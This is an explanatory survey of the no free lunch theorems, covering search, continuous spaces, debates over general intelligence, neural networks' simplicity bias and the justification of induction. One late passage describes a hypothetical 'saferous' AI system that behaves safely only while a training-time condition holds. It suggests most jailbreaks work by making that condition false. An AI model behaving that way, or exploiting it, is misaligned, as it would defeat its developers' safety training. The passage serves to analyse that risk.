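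A search method can also fail on simple functions. McDermott describes a trap, made by taking a function that hill climbing handles well and swapping its highest and lowest scores. The new function is almost as simple as the old one, but the steps that led to the best input now lead to the worst. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved an "almost no free lunch" theorem along these lines. As McDermott reports it, for every function on which a method beats random search, there is another of similar complexity on which it does worse than random search.

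### Giving simple functions more weight

One can also give simpler functions more weight instead of setting a limit on length. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) uses a prior in which each extra bit of Kolmogorov complexity halves a function's weight. This is close to the prior one would get by running coin tosses as a computer program.

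Everitt and colleagues prove that methods no longer tie under this prior if there are enough inputs. A needle at the first input has a short description however many inputs there are. Among about a million inputs, some other needle takes at least 19 bits to describe, and this number grows as inputs are added. The two functions belong to the same group but eventually get different weights, which breaks the tie. Everitt and colleagues also prove that methods differ in the expected number of tries needed to find the maximum, a natural measure of performance.

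The theorem does not guarantee a large advantage, since Everitt and colleagues show that no method can beat random search by more than a constant factor as the number of inputs grows. For any method that a computer can run, a second program can simulate the method on every possible function and pick the one on which it does worst. That program is only slightly longer than the method, so the worst function is fairly simple and its weight never falls below a fixed level. The expected number of tries therefore grows in proportion to the number of inputs.

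The constant in that proof can be tiny. For a method that takes 100 bits to describe, the result guarantees only that the method must try a fraction of the inputs on the order of 2<sup>−100</sup>. This is a lower limit on search time, so one method can still be far faster than another in practice. Everitt and colleagues describe the result as mainly of theoretical importance.

The needle functions impose a similar limit even on methods that no computer could run. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere among a million inputs, every method needs about 500,000 tries on average. The prior gives needle functions as a group at least a fixed share of the weight, however many inputs there are, so adding inputs doesn't make this slow case negligible.

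Simplicity therefore helps less in search than in prediction. On a needle function with a million inputs, a learner that predicts 0 everywhere is wrong about only one input, but that is the input a searcher needs to find.

### Infinite and continuous spaces

The theorems so far rely on counting functions, which requires finite sets of inputs and scores. If a cooking time can be any real number of minutes, there are infinitely many functions, and we can no longer take an average that weights them all equally. Mathematicians instead describe a random function by the probabilities of its scores at different inputs, and ask whether all methods do equally well on it.

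Auger and Teytaud concluded that no free lunch theorems essentially never hold in the continuous case. Alabert, Caballero and colleagues accept this theorem in *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the Continuum* (2014), but point out a gap in its proof. They also object that its assumptions seem chosen to rule out ties between methods, and give two examples in which methods do tie. In one, the score at every point is an independent draw from the same distribution. In the other, the function is constant and only its value is unknown.

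Neither example is very useful as a model of a real problem. If the independent draws come from a bell curve, for example, the scores almost certainly have no upper or lower bound, so there is no best input to find. Alabert and colleagues then add a standard condition, measurability, which makes it possible to average a function's scores over an interval. This rules out the first example, because with independent scores at infinitely many points, the random variation in any average over an interval cancels out completely. If the scores also have finite variance, only the flat functions remain.

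Rowe, Vose and Wright (2009), in *Reinterpreting No Free Lunch*, argue that the theorem appears to fail in continuous spaces because it is stated in terms of probability. They restate it without averages. Roughly, for any two methods and any function, there is another function on which the second method gets the same scores as the first gets on the original. Under some technical conditions, this holds for infinite sets of any size.

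These results are compatible. The matching between functions still exists in continuous spaces, but it no longer leads to a useful statement about averages. The theorem is also hard to avoid by posing a continuous problem, because a computer rounds cooking times and scores to finitely many values. This is partly why McDermott does not take up the dispute. Adjusting the time little by little helps a cook because similar times give similar oatmeal, which is an assumption about the function whether or not time is continuous.

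### Repeated tries, computing time and inside information

Search methods that can try the same input twice do not all perform equally well on average, even when all functions are equally likely. Suppose one of three cooking times for oatmeal is good. A forgetful cook who picks a time at random each morning needs three tries on average, while a cook who never repeats a time needs two. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that methods which revisit inputs break the closure condition. Keeping a record of past tries solves this problem only if the same input always gets the same score. If the oatmeal varies from day to day, trying a promising time again can be worthwhile.

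The theorems also assume that methods differ only in the inputs they try. *Evaluation of Evolutionary and Genetic Optimizers* points out that they treat every method as using the scores in the same way to produce a result. Suppose two cooks both try short and then medium, and one chooses the better of the two while the other chooses whichever was tried last. The first gets good oatmeal on six of the eight functions and the second on four. McDermott mentions a related exception for self-play, where candidates compete against one another and a method can waste its tries on weak opponents.

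The theorems ignore computing time, including the time it takes to calculate the scores. Rowe and colleagues quote Droste, Jansen and Wegener's remark that for a function picked at random, there would probably not be enough time to calculate even one score. This is a good reason to doubt that the average over all functions describes real work. McDermott thinks this objection is not enough to escape the stronger theorem about closed sets, since a closed set may contain only functions that are quick to compute. The set of needle functions is an example.

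The theorems cover "black-box" methods, which use only the scores of the inputs they have tried. Methods that also use a problem's internal structure depart further from the theorems. A method that uses a function's gradient (its slope at a point) has more information than the scores alone. So does a route planner with a table of distances, which can calculate how changing one part of a trip will affect its total length without scoring the whole new trip.

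Programs scored on test cases also have inner structure. McDermott considers programs that take two true-or-false inputs, which gives four test cases. If the correct program is "both are true", then "both are true" scores 4, "at least one is true" scores 2 and "the first is false" scores 1. The last two scores cannot be swapped, because a score of 4 for "both are true" determines the right answer to every test case, and therefore the score of every other program.

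### Common misreadings

McDermott lists several ways researchers misuse the theorems. One is to compare different search spaces, for example by expecting a method that plans round trips well to fit formulas to data badly. The theorems balance gains and losses only among functions on one fixed set of inputs, and trips and formulas are different inputs. They don't even imply that a method that does well with 50 cities will do badly with 60.

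Another mistake is to underestimate how many functions the theorems cover. Woodward and Neil argued that travelling salesman problems satisfy the condition because renumbering the cities gives another travelling salesman problem. McDermott replies that this confuses shuffling cities with shuffling scores. Six cities can be renumbered in only 720 ways, but if their 60 possible round trips all have different scores, those scores can be shuffled in about 8 × 10<sup>81</sup> ways.

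Some researchers treat their own experiments as evidence for the theorems. Ciuffo and Punzo ran 42 experiments with traffic simulations, found that different algorithms did best in different cases, and wrote that this proved the theorems valid in their field. But the theorems are already proved, and they imply nothing about a set of 42 problems unless the set meets their conditions. The results may well show that no single algorithm suits every traffic simulation, but they don't show that the theorems apply to traffic simulations.

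McDermott also objects to the common advice that an algorithm must use "domain knowledge" to beat random search. In the mathematics, a domain is just a subset of functions, but most readers will think of a field such as vehicle routing. One method could beat random search in every such field if its losses all fell on functions that nobody wants to optimise. He thinks it unlikely that one algorithm is best on all real problems, but says the evidence for this comes from experience, not the theorems. In his view, decades of trial and error have already specialised familiar general-purpose methods to the kinds of problems people tend to have.

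McDermott's view conflicts with that of Wolpert and Macready, who hold that only known structure can justify a choice of algorithm. McDermott answers that an algorithm's performance does not depend on what its user knows. He is right about performance, since hill climbing works on a smooth function even if its user has never heard of smoothness. But Wolpert and Macready are talking about justification, and a user who cannot say why a method worked on past problems still needs some reason to expect it to work on the next one.

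## Whether the theorems rule out a general-purpose learner

François Chollet's 2017 essay on the intelligence explosion uses the no free lunch theorems in a four-step argument that general intelligence does not exist. Eliezer Yudkowsky quoted and answered the essay passage by passage in a reply published by MIRI.

1. By the no free lunch theorem, no problem-solving algorithm can outperform random chance across all possible problems.
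2. If intelligence is a problem-solving algorithm, we can understand it only with respect to a specific problem.
3. The intelligent systems we know are all highly specialised. A Go program plays Go, an octopus is good at being an octopus, and a human is good at being human.
4. So there is no such thing as general intelligence.

The theorem is correct if "all possible problems" means that every target function counts equally. But it doesn't follow that an intelligence has to suit one specific problem. Performance depends on which problems are likely, so an intelligence has to suit some distribution of problems, which can be very wide. Chollet's remark about Go programs and octopuses is an observation about existing systems and doesn't depend on any theorem.

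Goldfeder and colleagues give a newer version of the argument. They hold that a useful definition of AGI must describe something feasible, and they argue that an AGI able to do everything computable is not feasible. They cite the theorem for the claim that no single algorithm works best for every problem, and add that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. They also object that a definition covering only what humans can do, or only paid work, no longer describes anything general.

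No algorithm can be better than all others on every problem, because the theorems show that all algorithms have the same average performance across all possible problems. But a general-purpose learner does not have to be the best at everything. A family doctor knows less about hearts than a cardiologist and can still treat most patients who come in.

### The theorem and the energy budget

The point about energy is a separate claim from the theorem, though Goldfeder and colleagues present it as another way of framing it. The averaging theorems would hold even for a learner with unlimited memory and time, because the data don't determine the unseen cases. They also imply that a specialist and a generalist perform equally well, whereas the energy claim implies that the specialist performs better.

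A student with 600 hours for languages could spend them all on Finnish, or spend 200 each on Finnish, Korean and Swahili. The second plan will probably leave the student with worse Finnish, but more hours would fix that. The theorem covers problems like predicting the rest of a book whose words are independent random draws, where no number of hours would help.

The energy claim also assumes that each task requires its own share of the effort. But a child who learns to carry digits can add any two whole numbers that fit on the page, and can use the same method for longer numbers on a longer page. As the number of possible sums grows, the learning effort per sum shrinks towards zero without loss of accuracy.

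Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure. But they warn of "negative transfer", in which tasks compete for a model's capacity or push its parameters in conflicting directions, making the model worse. Their main example is AlphaFold, which greatly improved the prediction of protein shapes through training and design aimed at that one task. They doubt that a system that had to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either.

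This is a good reason to expect specialists to do better when budgets are equal, but it does not settle by how much. *No free lunch theorem is irrelevant*, a forum post, makes this point and adds that the gap has to close on some tasks, since accuracy at arithmetic cannot exceed 100%. The post also suggests raising the budget and combining the specialists into one large system. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly make an exception for a system that recovers specialisation internally, for example by routing each query to a dedicated part of the model. A protein model and a laundry model with a switch between them would be a single system that does both jobs, using roughly the resources of the two combined. For any finite list of tasks, then, the energy claim is about the resources a general system needs.

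Goldfeder and colleagues also appeal to computational complexity. Planning problems can take an impractical amount of computing in the worst case, so they see no reason to expect broad competence to take little computing. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, an article on a website about AI alignment, discusses a similar worry about proteins. Finding the lowest-energy fold of an arbitrary protein is, in theory, a very hard problem. But living things use proteins that fold reliably, and a method that works on those proteins doesn't need to work in the worst case.

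### Generality relative to a set of tasks

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, uses the theorem to argue that anyone who claims a system has AGI must specify a family of tasks, the probability of each task, a way to score performance and a resource budget. Without these, Majumdar writes, the claim is "not false but undefined".

The proof that AGI is relative in this sense is short and doesn't need a no free lunch theorem. A system that does well on one task and badly on another passes the test if only the first task ever comes up, and fails if only the second does. The same reasoning applies to almost any practical ability. Whether someone is a good driver depends on the roads, but people still find it useful to say that someone drives well.

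Majumdar also argues that an arbitrarily small change in the mix of tasks can destroy a system's generality, but the proof works only for changes larger than the share of tasks the system is allowed to fail. Breadth, one of the paper's requirements, sets that limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and the system fails on 2%. If 6% of the probability moves to a task it cannot do, it no longer qualifies as general. If only 1% moves, its failures rise to about 3% and it still qualifies.

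Chollet had already moved towards a relative view of generality. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), his later paper on defining and testing intelligence, he repeats the theorem but grants that "every possible problem" refers to a uniform distribution, which does not fit the tasks that matter in our universe. His case for specialisation there rests mostly on evidence about people. They quickly find a nearly shortest round trip through a few points on a map, a task that resembles navigation. If the goal is the longest trip, they do worse than the very simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point. They are good at shape puzzles in two dimensions, much weaker in three and almost helpless in four.

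Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness. Human bodies evolved for running on the savanna but can also climb Mount Everest and swim across lakes, though they are unfit for almost all of the universe. He concludes that generality is a matter of degree, which depends on how wide a range of tasks a system covers and how efficiently it turns experience into new skills within that range. On this account, machines could in theory match the human range and might generalise better within it than people do. This conclusion is much weaker than that of the 2017 essay.

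### The structured-world reply

The most common reply to the argument is that the real world is not a uniform mixture of all possible worlds. In his December 2017 blog post *Quickies*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson called the theorem trivial because it means only that nobody can outperform brute-force search on random instances of an optimisation problem. He thought that citing it to claim anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay but nothing close to a proof of impossibility. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's near-certainty of the opposite view.

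Yudkowsky describes our universe as "low-entropy", or far more orderly than a random arrangement. After a million heads in a row, the next toss is more likely to be heads. He argues that some methods are more general than others in such a universe, and he compares four predictors of coin tosses. One always gives heads a probability of 73%, which is ideal only for a coin that lands heads 73% of the time. Laplace's rule of succession can learn the bias of any coin. A human can also spot patterns in the order of the tosses. Solomonoff induction, if anyone could run it, would learn any sequence that a program much shorter than the data can generate.

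In this ordering, a method is more general if it works in more of the environments that the real world is likely to produce. Yudkowsky's other example is the Moon. Humans did not evolve for it, but they can work there because it shares deep regularities with the Earth. For instance, an electron's charge is the same there from one measurement to the next. He agrees with Chollet that human intelligence would fail in a universe without such regularities, but does not think this matters for the effects of AI in our own.

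*The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, another forum post, dismisses the theorems because we need intelligence that works in almost all environments, not in every one. This reply works only if "almost all" refers to the environments we are likely to meet. If we count all environments equally, every method performs at about the level of chance in almost all of them. For example, with 1,000 yes-or-no predictions to make, any method gets between 450 and 550 right on more than 99% of target functions.

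Arbital also notes that some no free lunch theorems do apply to our universe. The second law of thermodynamics can be seen as one, and it rules out perpetual motion machines. So anyone who dismisses a theorem because the universe is special has to check whether it is special in a way that breaks that theorem's conditions.

### What generality costs

Even in a structured world, a broad learner might have to give up a lot of performance on problems without structure. Yudkowsky says the loss is small, and we can calculate it from his coin example.

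We can measure a predictor's loss as log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave to the actual outcome, so the loss is larger the less likely it thought that outcome was. A predictor that always gives heads and tails an even chance has a loss of 1 bit per toss, or 1,000 bits for any sequence of 1,000 tosses. No predictor has a lower average loss over all sequences of that length.

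Laplace's rule gives the first head a probability of 1/2, the second 2/3, the third 3/4 and so on. For 1,000 heads in a row, the product of these probabilities is 1/1,001, so the total log loss is about 10 bits.

A mixture of the two predictors gives any whole sequence the average of their probabilities. That average is at least half the coin-flip predictor's probability, and halving a probability adds 1 bit to the log loss. The mixture's total loss is therefore at most 1 bit more than the coin-flip predictor's, even over 1,000 tosses. On a run of 1,000 heads, the mixture's probability is about 1/2,002, so its loss is about 11 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for the coin-flip predictor.

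| 1,000 tosses containing | Coin-flip predictor | Always 73% heads | Laplace's rule | Half-and-half mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 730 heads | 1,000 | 841 | 846 | 847 |
| 70 heads | 1,000 | 1,789 | 372 | 373 |
| 1,000 heads | 1,000 | 454 | 10 | 11 |
| 500 heads | 1,000 | 1,172 | 1,005 | 1,001 |

The 73% predictor is the specialist. It beats Laplace's rule by 5 bits on the kind of sequence it was built for, but loses by more than 1,400 bits when the coin favours tails. The last row includes sequences that alternate perfectly between heads and tails. A human would soon predict those, but none of these four predictors can, because they ignore order.

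This does not contradict the averaging theorems. Over all 2<sup>1,000</sup> sequences, the mixture does slightly worse on average than the coin-flip predictor. A predictor can save 10 bits or more on at most one sequence in 1,024, and that limit halves with each further bit. But the mixture loses at most 1 bit on any sequence and saves 989 on a run of heads. It therefore does better on average than the coin-flip predictor if such runs make up more than about one in 990 of the sequences it is given.

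Adding more predictors also adds little to the loss. An equal mixture of a thousand predictors does worse than the best of them by at most 10 bits, and an equal mixture of a million by at most 20. Solomonoff induction extends the idea to all programs.

The small loss from being general depends partly on the scoring. If a predictor must guess heads or tails and we count only correct guesses, every method averages exactly 500 out of 1,000 over all possible sequences. Breadth can also require more tries in search. A cook who alternates between two search methods needs at most twice as many tries as the faster method alone, but alternating among a thousand methods could multiply the tries by a thousand. Everitt and colleagues found that giving simple functions more weight makes some search methods better than others, though not necessarily by much.

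### Simplicity in data and in neural networks

The structured-world reply holds only if real problems in different fields share some structure and one kind of learner can use it in all of them. Goldblum and colleagues tested both conditions in experiments published in 2024, using models that are now several generations old.

They first measured how far the labels in real datasets can be compressed. A trained network helps because one can store a compact form of the network and a short list of corrections to its predictions instead of the labels themselves. The labels of two standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tried took up much less space this way than random labels would. They could therefore reject, with extremely high confidence, the hypothesis that the image labels were drawn uniformly at random.

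Goldblum and colleagues then tested convolutional networks on data that such networks were not designed for. Convolutional networks suit photographs because their design assumes that neighbouring pixels are related. They took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image with one pixel per column. Neighbouring pixels in these images had no special connection, but the networks still predicted well. They also calculated an upper limit on the error from how far the trained network could be compressed, and this limit was close to the error they measured. This suggests that a bias towards simple functions, rather than anything specific to photographs, explains most of the networks' success on the tables.

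Language models showed a similar bias. The team generated number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. As complexity rose, the probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave to a sequence fell exponentially. The largest version, with 175 billion parameters, gave simple sequences more probability than much smaller versions did.

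GPT-3 might have picked up this bias from its training text. To check, Goldblum and colleagues used untrained copies of GPT-2, a smaller model, to generate sequences of zeros and ones. These copies, whose parameters were still random, produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than complex ones, so part of the bias comes from the design of the network. Training strengthened the tendency.

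Goldblum and colleagues also question the common advice that a person has to choose a suitable model for each problem. Suppose a procedure tries 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. With probability above 99%, that model's error on new examples from the same source will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. This guarantee would hold even in a uniformly random world, but every model there would do no better than chance on both the held-back and the new examples. The procedure can only find a good model if there is one among the models it tries.

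People mostly collect and publish data about things they expect to be predictable, so public datasets may be simpler than the full range of problems someone might want to solve. The compression test cannot remove this limit on the evidence. The convolutional networks did well on the tables, but this does not show that they beat methods designed for tables.

Such experiments don't easily show whether the simplicity bias causes good predictions or merely accompanies them. To test this, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) varied the strength of the bias in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Their 2023 preprint, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, describes the design. Each input is a string of seven zeros and ones, so there are 128 inputs, and about 3 × 10<sup>38</sup> possible target functions that assign each input a yes or a no. The researchers trained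 a network on 64 of the inputs until it made no mistakes on them, then tested it on the other 64. About 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> of the functions fit any such training set.

In this type of network, starting from larger random weights weakens the bias towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues compared a strongly biased network, a weakly biased one and an unbiased learner that picked at random among all the functions that fit the training data. The strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the weakly biased one on simple targets, but both did poorly on very complex targets. The unbiased learner performed at chance throughout. Mingard and colleagues note that the three learners would do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets, as the averaging theorem implies.

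Before training, even the weakly biased network was about 10<sup>25</sup> times more likely to compute one of the simplest functions than an average one. That was not enough to offset the far greater number of complex functions, which roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. In the strongly biased network, each extra bit also roughly halves the probability of each function, so the two effects cancel and complex functions do not outweigh simple ones. The 2025 paper describes this cancellation as exact.

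These networks and problems were tiny, but the experiment supports the part of the structured-world reply that most needs evidence. The same network with the same data went from good predictions to poor ones when its bias changed, and the strong bias helped only when the target was simple. Neither set of experiments can show whether anyone is justified in expecting the next problem to be simple.

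### Human brains as a counterexample

Another reply, from Arbital, does not depend on measuring simplicity. A human brain is a physical system, so any theorem that prohibited machine intelligence in general would also prohibit human intelligence. Since human intelligence works in the real world, no such theorem can stop an intelligence from working "at least that well".

This reply refutes the claim that the theorems make intelligent machines impossible, but it shows only that they do not exclude human-level ability. A machine more general than any person might still be out of reach, and the reply does not explain how to build even a human-level one. It also fails to address part of the argument made by Chollet and by Goldfeder et al., who agree that human intelligence exists but deny that it is general.

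Yudkowsky extends the reply by comparing humans with chimpanzees. He argues that if being specialised for an environment prevented large gains in intelligence, it should have kept humans from becoming so much more capable than other primates. The comparison shows that specialisation does not rule out a large gap in ability, but not that there is room for another gap of that size above humans.

Machines clearly have some room to exceed human performance in narrow areas. Yudkowsky cites AlphaGo Zero, which reached a far superhuman level at Go in three days of playing against itself, without records of human games. Goldfeder and colleagues note that ordinary modern computers play chess much better than Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest human player. They use this to show how limited humans are, but it is equally good evidence that human performance does not limit what machines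 can achieve, at least in chess.

### General and universal intelligence

The dispute became public again in December 2025. The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports that LeCun dismissed the concept on a podcast, arguing that human intelligence is highly specialised and that its apparent generality is an illusion. He too gave chess as an example, saying that people lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

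Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from, but argued that a general system could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He described brains and large AI models as approximations of a Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. As for chess, he found it amazing that brains that evolved for hunting and gathering had invented the game at all.

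Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, responded in 2026. They take universal intelligence to mean acting intelligently in every computable environment, and general intelligence, in Hassabis's sense, to mean being able to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. In their view, humans have neither. Even if brains are approximately Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, people have finite memory, time and attention and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They write that we feel general because we cannot perceive our own blind spots.

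Hassabis's argument has a gap, because a machine that can run any program can't necessarily learn any task. An ordinary laptop is an approximate Turing machine too, but it learns nothing until someone installs a learning program. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the networks behind most current language models, do a limited amount of computation for each input and are not full Turing machines, because they can take in only a finite amount of text.

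"Anything computable" is also too strong if taken literally. For any learner that follows a fixed computable rule, someone could write a program that works out the learner's next prediction and outputs the opposite. The learner would be wrong about every term of this computable sequence, however much data it gets. But the sequence is made to defeat one particular learner, and a different learner could predict it. The example gives little reason to doubt that a learner could handle the tasks people care about.

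The rejoinder about the tiny sliver has a different weakness, which is that the sliver is tiny for every physical system, whether it is a person, a specialised program or the most general machine anyone could build. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible pictures made of a million black or white pixels. A rule that sorts them into two groups puts each picture in one or the other, so there are 2 raised to the power of 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> such rules. A brain or computer with *N* bits of memory can be in at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> states, so it can represent at most 2<sup>*N*</sup> of those rules, and no physical memory comes anywhere near 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> bits. The count also treats all rules as equally important, as the uniform average does, so it doesn't establish whether the rules inside the sliver are the useful ones.

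The two sides disagree less than they seem to about what machines could do. Goldfeder and colleagues want AI research to aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, a system that could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do and could also learn useful tasks that humans cannot. Many people would call that a general-purpose learner. The two sides still disagree about whether a single model can do this efficiently or whether it takes a collection of specialized models. The answer depends on resources and on how much structure the tasks share.

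### How broad current models are

Research practice has moved towards broad models. Goldblum and colleagues describe how single neural architectures replaced methods designed for one purpose, such as recognising shapes in photographs. By 2024, transformers handled images, text and tables. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that some of the most general-looking models get their best results through internal specialisation, sending each query to a small part of the network. Such a model fits both descriptions, because it is a single system that serves many purposes and has specialised parts.

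Hassabis's claims about generality in December 2025 concerned what is possible in principle. A month later, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, he said that the AI systems of the time were "nowhere near" human-level AGI (Fortune, 2026). The Decoder later quoted Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, as saying that 2026 models were strong at code and mathematics and that their reasoning kept getting more general. He said he would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier, but that they still could not learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs.

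A broad model can also be much better at some tasks than others. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several definitions of AGI and notes that a system can outperform an educated adult on tasks that depend on knowledge while scoring near the bottom on the novel reasoning puzzles in ARC-AGI. These puzzles are based on Chollet's definition of intelligence and are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation. Whether such a system counts as general depends on the definition. A definition based on performance may be so loose that existing systems easily meet it, while one based on ARC-AGI may be so narrow that it mainly measures skill at one kind of puzzle.

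## Whether the assumption of structure can be justified

According to the structured-world reply, learners succeed because real problems are orderly and the learners' biases suit that order. Wolpert agrees that target functions are not all equally likely, but he argues that this doesn't justify preferring one method to another unless we specify which functions we expect. He supports this with a second averaging theorem, which compares methods across all possible priors.

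### Averaging over priors

In the kitchen with three cooking times there are eight possible functions, so a prior is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. One list might give 001 a probability of 1. Another might give 100 a probability of 0.9 and share the rest among the other seven. If all such lists count equally, every function is treated alike, so the average probability of each is 1/8. A method's expected performance is a sum of probabilities multiplied by scores, so its average over all the lists equals its performance when every function has probability 1/8, and in that case all methods tie. If Ada beats Ben on one set of priors, Ben must therefore beat Ada by the same total on the remaining priors.

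Sterkenburg and Grünwald quote Wolpert's 1996 conclusion that uniform distributions are the average case and not an odd exception. They reply that this average counts all priors equally, and that nobody has given a reason for doing that either. They also think Wolpert's critics should have asked him to defend the uniform distribution instead of proposing non-uniform ones, which the critics then had to defend. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, rejects complaints of this kind, repeating that the theorems are a mathematical tool and assume nothing about how the universe works.

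Anyone who concludes from the uniform average that all learning methods are equally good has to defend using that average, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald are right that Wolpert has not done so. The more modest conclusion, that the claim "the world is not uniform" is too vague to favour any method, does not depend on an average. It requires only that some non-uniform priors favour Ada and others favour Ben, as the two kitchens described earlier show.

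### Picking the best performer or the worst

Researchers often choose between learning algorithms by cross-validation, keeping the one that best predicts held-back data. Wolpert compares this with anti-cross-validation, which keeps the one that does worst.

Suppose the visitor to the town with eight bus routes has found that routes 1 to 5 all run on Sundays, and is choosing between two algorithms. The majority rule predicts that the other routes do whatever most of the known routes do, and the minority rule predicts the opposite. To cross-validate, the visitor hides each known answer in turn and predicts it from the other four. The majority rule gets all five right and the minority rule gets all five wrong. Cross-validation therefore picks the majority rule, which predicts that routes 6, 7 and 8 run, while anti-cross-validation picks the minority rule, which predicts that they don't.

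Cross-validation predicts routes 6 to 8 correctly if all routes in the town share a timetable, while anti-cross-validation predicts them correctly if they belong to a company that closes on Sundays. The two methods have the same average accuracy over the eight possible answers for those routes, as any two forecasts do.

The two forecasts are opposites, so their scores always add up to 3. Any assumption about the town that makes anti-cross-validation better than guessing therefore makes cross-validation worse than guessing. In his 2021 paper, Wolpert uses a similar pair of algorithms to show that we can't guarantee cross-validation will succeed whenever some method does.

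Hardly any scientist would choose anti-cross-validation. Wolpert describes cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, in which researchers judge theories by later experiments. He notes that scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or short descriptions, but not about whether to test on new data. Yet nobody has written down the assumption that would justify such testing. He also imagines two universes that have produced the same experimental results so far and differ only in later ones. Scientists cannot use the results so far to tell which universe they live in.

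### Why a small family of rules does not settle the choice

Common advice is to choose a rule from a small family, because such a rule is unlikely to fit the data by luck. This advice does not fully settle which rule to choose. In the puzzle that Ebtekar and colleagues set with the whole numbers from 0 to 18, for example, the line *f*(*x*) = *x* and the cubic *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11) both fit the three observations but disagree about the input 0.

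The family of all formulas up to cubics has 19<sup>4</sup>, or 130,321, members. Whatever the three observations are, 19 of those formulas fit them, so a perfect fit from this family is no evidence of anything. Statisticians call this danger overfitting. The family of straight lines has only 361 members, and if the three outputs were random, some line would fit them only one time in 19, so a perfect fit seems to favour the line.

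But the cubic also belongs to a family of 361 formulas of the form *x*<sup>3</sup> − 4*x*<sup>2</sup> + *ax* + *b*. Some member of that family would also fit three random outputs one time in 19. No line matches any formula in the cubic's family on more than three of the 19 inputs, so if either rule is true, the other's family contains nothing close to it. A small family protects a learner from overfitting, but its size doesn't indicate whether it contains anything close to the true rule.

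Guarantees against overfitting require the learner to choose a family before seeing the data, and one could object that Ebtekar and colleagues built the cubic's family afterwards. But a learner who had happened to choose that family beforehand would have had the same guarantee as one who chose the lines. Almost nobody would choose it, because of a preference they already had. Preferring low powers of *x* is not a safe general rule either. The function that gives 0 for inputs below 10 and 10 for the rest is easy to describe, but low-degree formulas fit it badly.

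Ebtekar and colleagues give a version of the problem for AI safety. Suppose developers train a system to give safe responses, and some condition holds throughout training but not afterwards. They define "saferous" to mean safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. The training data fit "safe" and "saferous" equally well. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that most jailbreaks, prompts that get a language model to ignore its safety training, work by making such a condition false.

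### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the dispute rests on a mistaken picture of learning algorithms. The averaging theorems treat an algorithm as something that turns data into predictions. But many standard algorithms need a second input, a model, which may be a list of candidate rules or a prior. For example, an algorithm that picks the best-fitting rule cannot run without a list to pick from. The bias is in the list, and we can ask how well the algorithm does with any given list.

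Learning theory answers that question. Suppose the examples are independent random draws from one source, and the list has *N* rules. After *n* examples, the expected error of the best-fitting rule exceeds the error of the best rule on the list by at most

√(ln *N* / 2*n*)

With 1,000 rules and 1,000 examples, that is about 6 percentage points, and with a million rules it is only about 8. By the same calculation, someone who picks the worst-fitting rule ends up, on average, within 6 or 8 points of the worst rule on the list. Cross-validation is similarly guaranteed to come close to the best algorithm it considers, while anti-cross-validation comes close to the worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that it is absurd to call the two equally justified.

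This is consistent with the averaging theorems, because the guarantee describes how often samples mislead in a given city, while the theorems describe what to expect after seeing one particular sample. For example, a visitor to a city with a million bus routes might check 1,000 at random. In any such city, the share of checked routes that run on Sundays will usually be within three percentage points of the share for the whole city. But if all possible cities count equally, then in almost every city almost exactly half the routes run on Sundays. A sample in which 60% run is then a very rare fluke, and it gives the visitor no reason to forecast that most of the others run too, because each unchecked route is still as likely to run as not.

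Wolpert objects that such guarantees hold fixed the target function, which the learner doesn't know, and average over possible data, even though the learner knows which data it has. To use these guarantees to predict unseen cases, the learner has to assume something about which functions are likely.

The guarantee also depends on random sampling. The visitor who checked routes 1 to 5 in order has no guarantee about routes 6 to 8, because a different company might run them. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that part of the bias enters through the assumption that old and new examples come from the same source.

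Sterkenburg and Grünwald also accept that someone still has to justify the model. They draw on the philosophers Sober and Okasha, who argue that inductive inferences rest on many local assumptions rather than a single principle that nature is uniform. A chemist who melts one sample of a pure metal and expects other samples to melt at the same temperature relies on a belief about metals. That belief came from earlier inferences, which had assumptions of their own. This avoids Hume's circle but leaves a chain of justifications that may never end. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that justifying a machine's predictions eventually leads back to Hume's original problem. They add that their account is harder to apply to deep neural networks, where people disagree about which part is the method and which is the model.

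### Solomonoff induction

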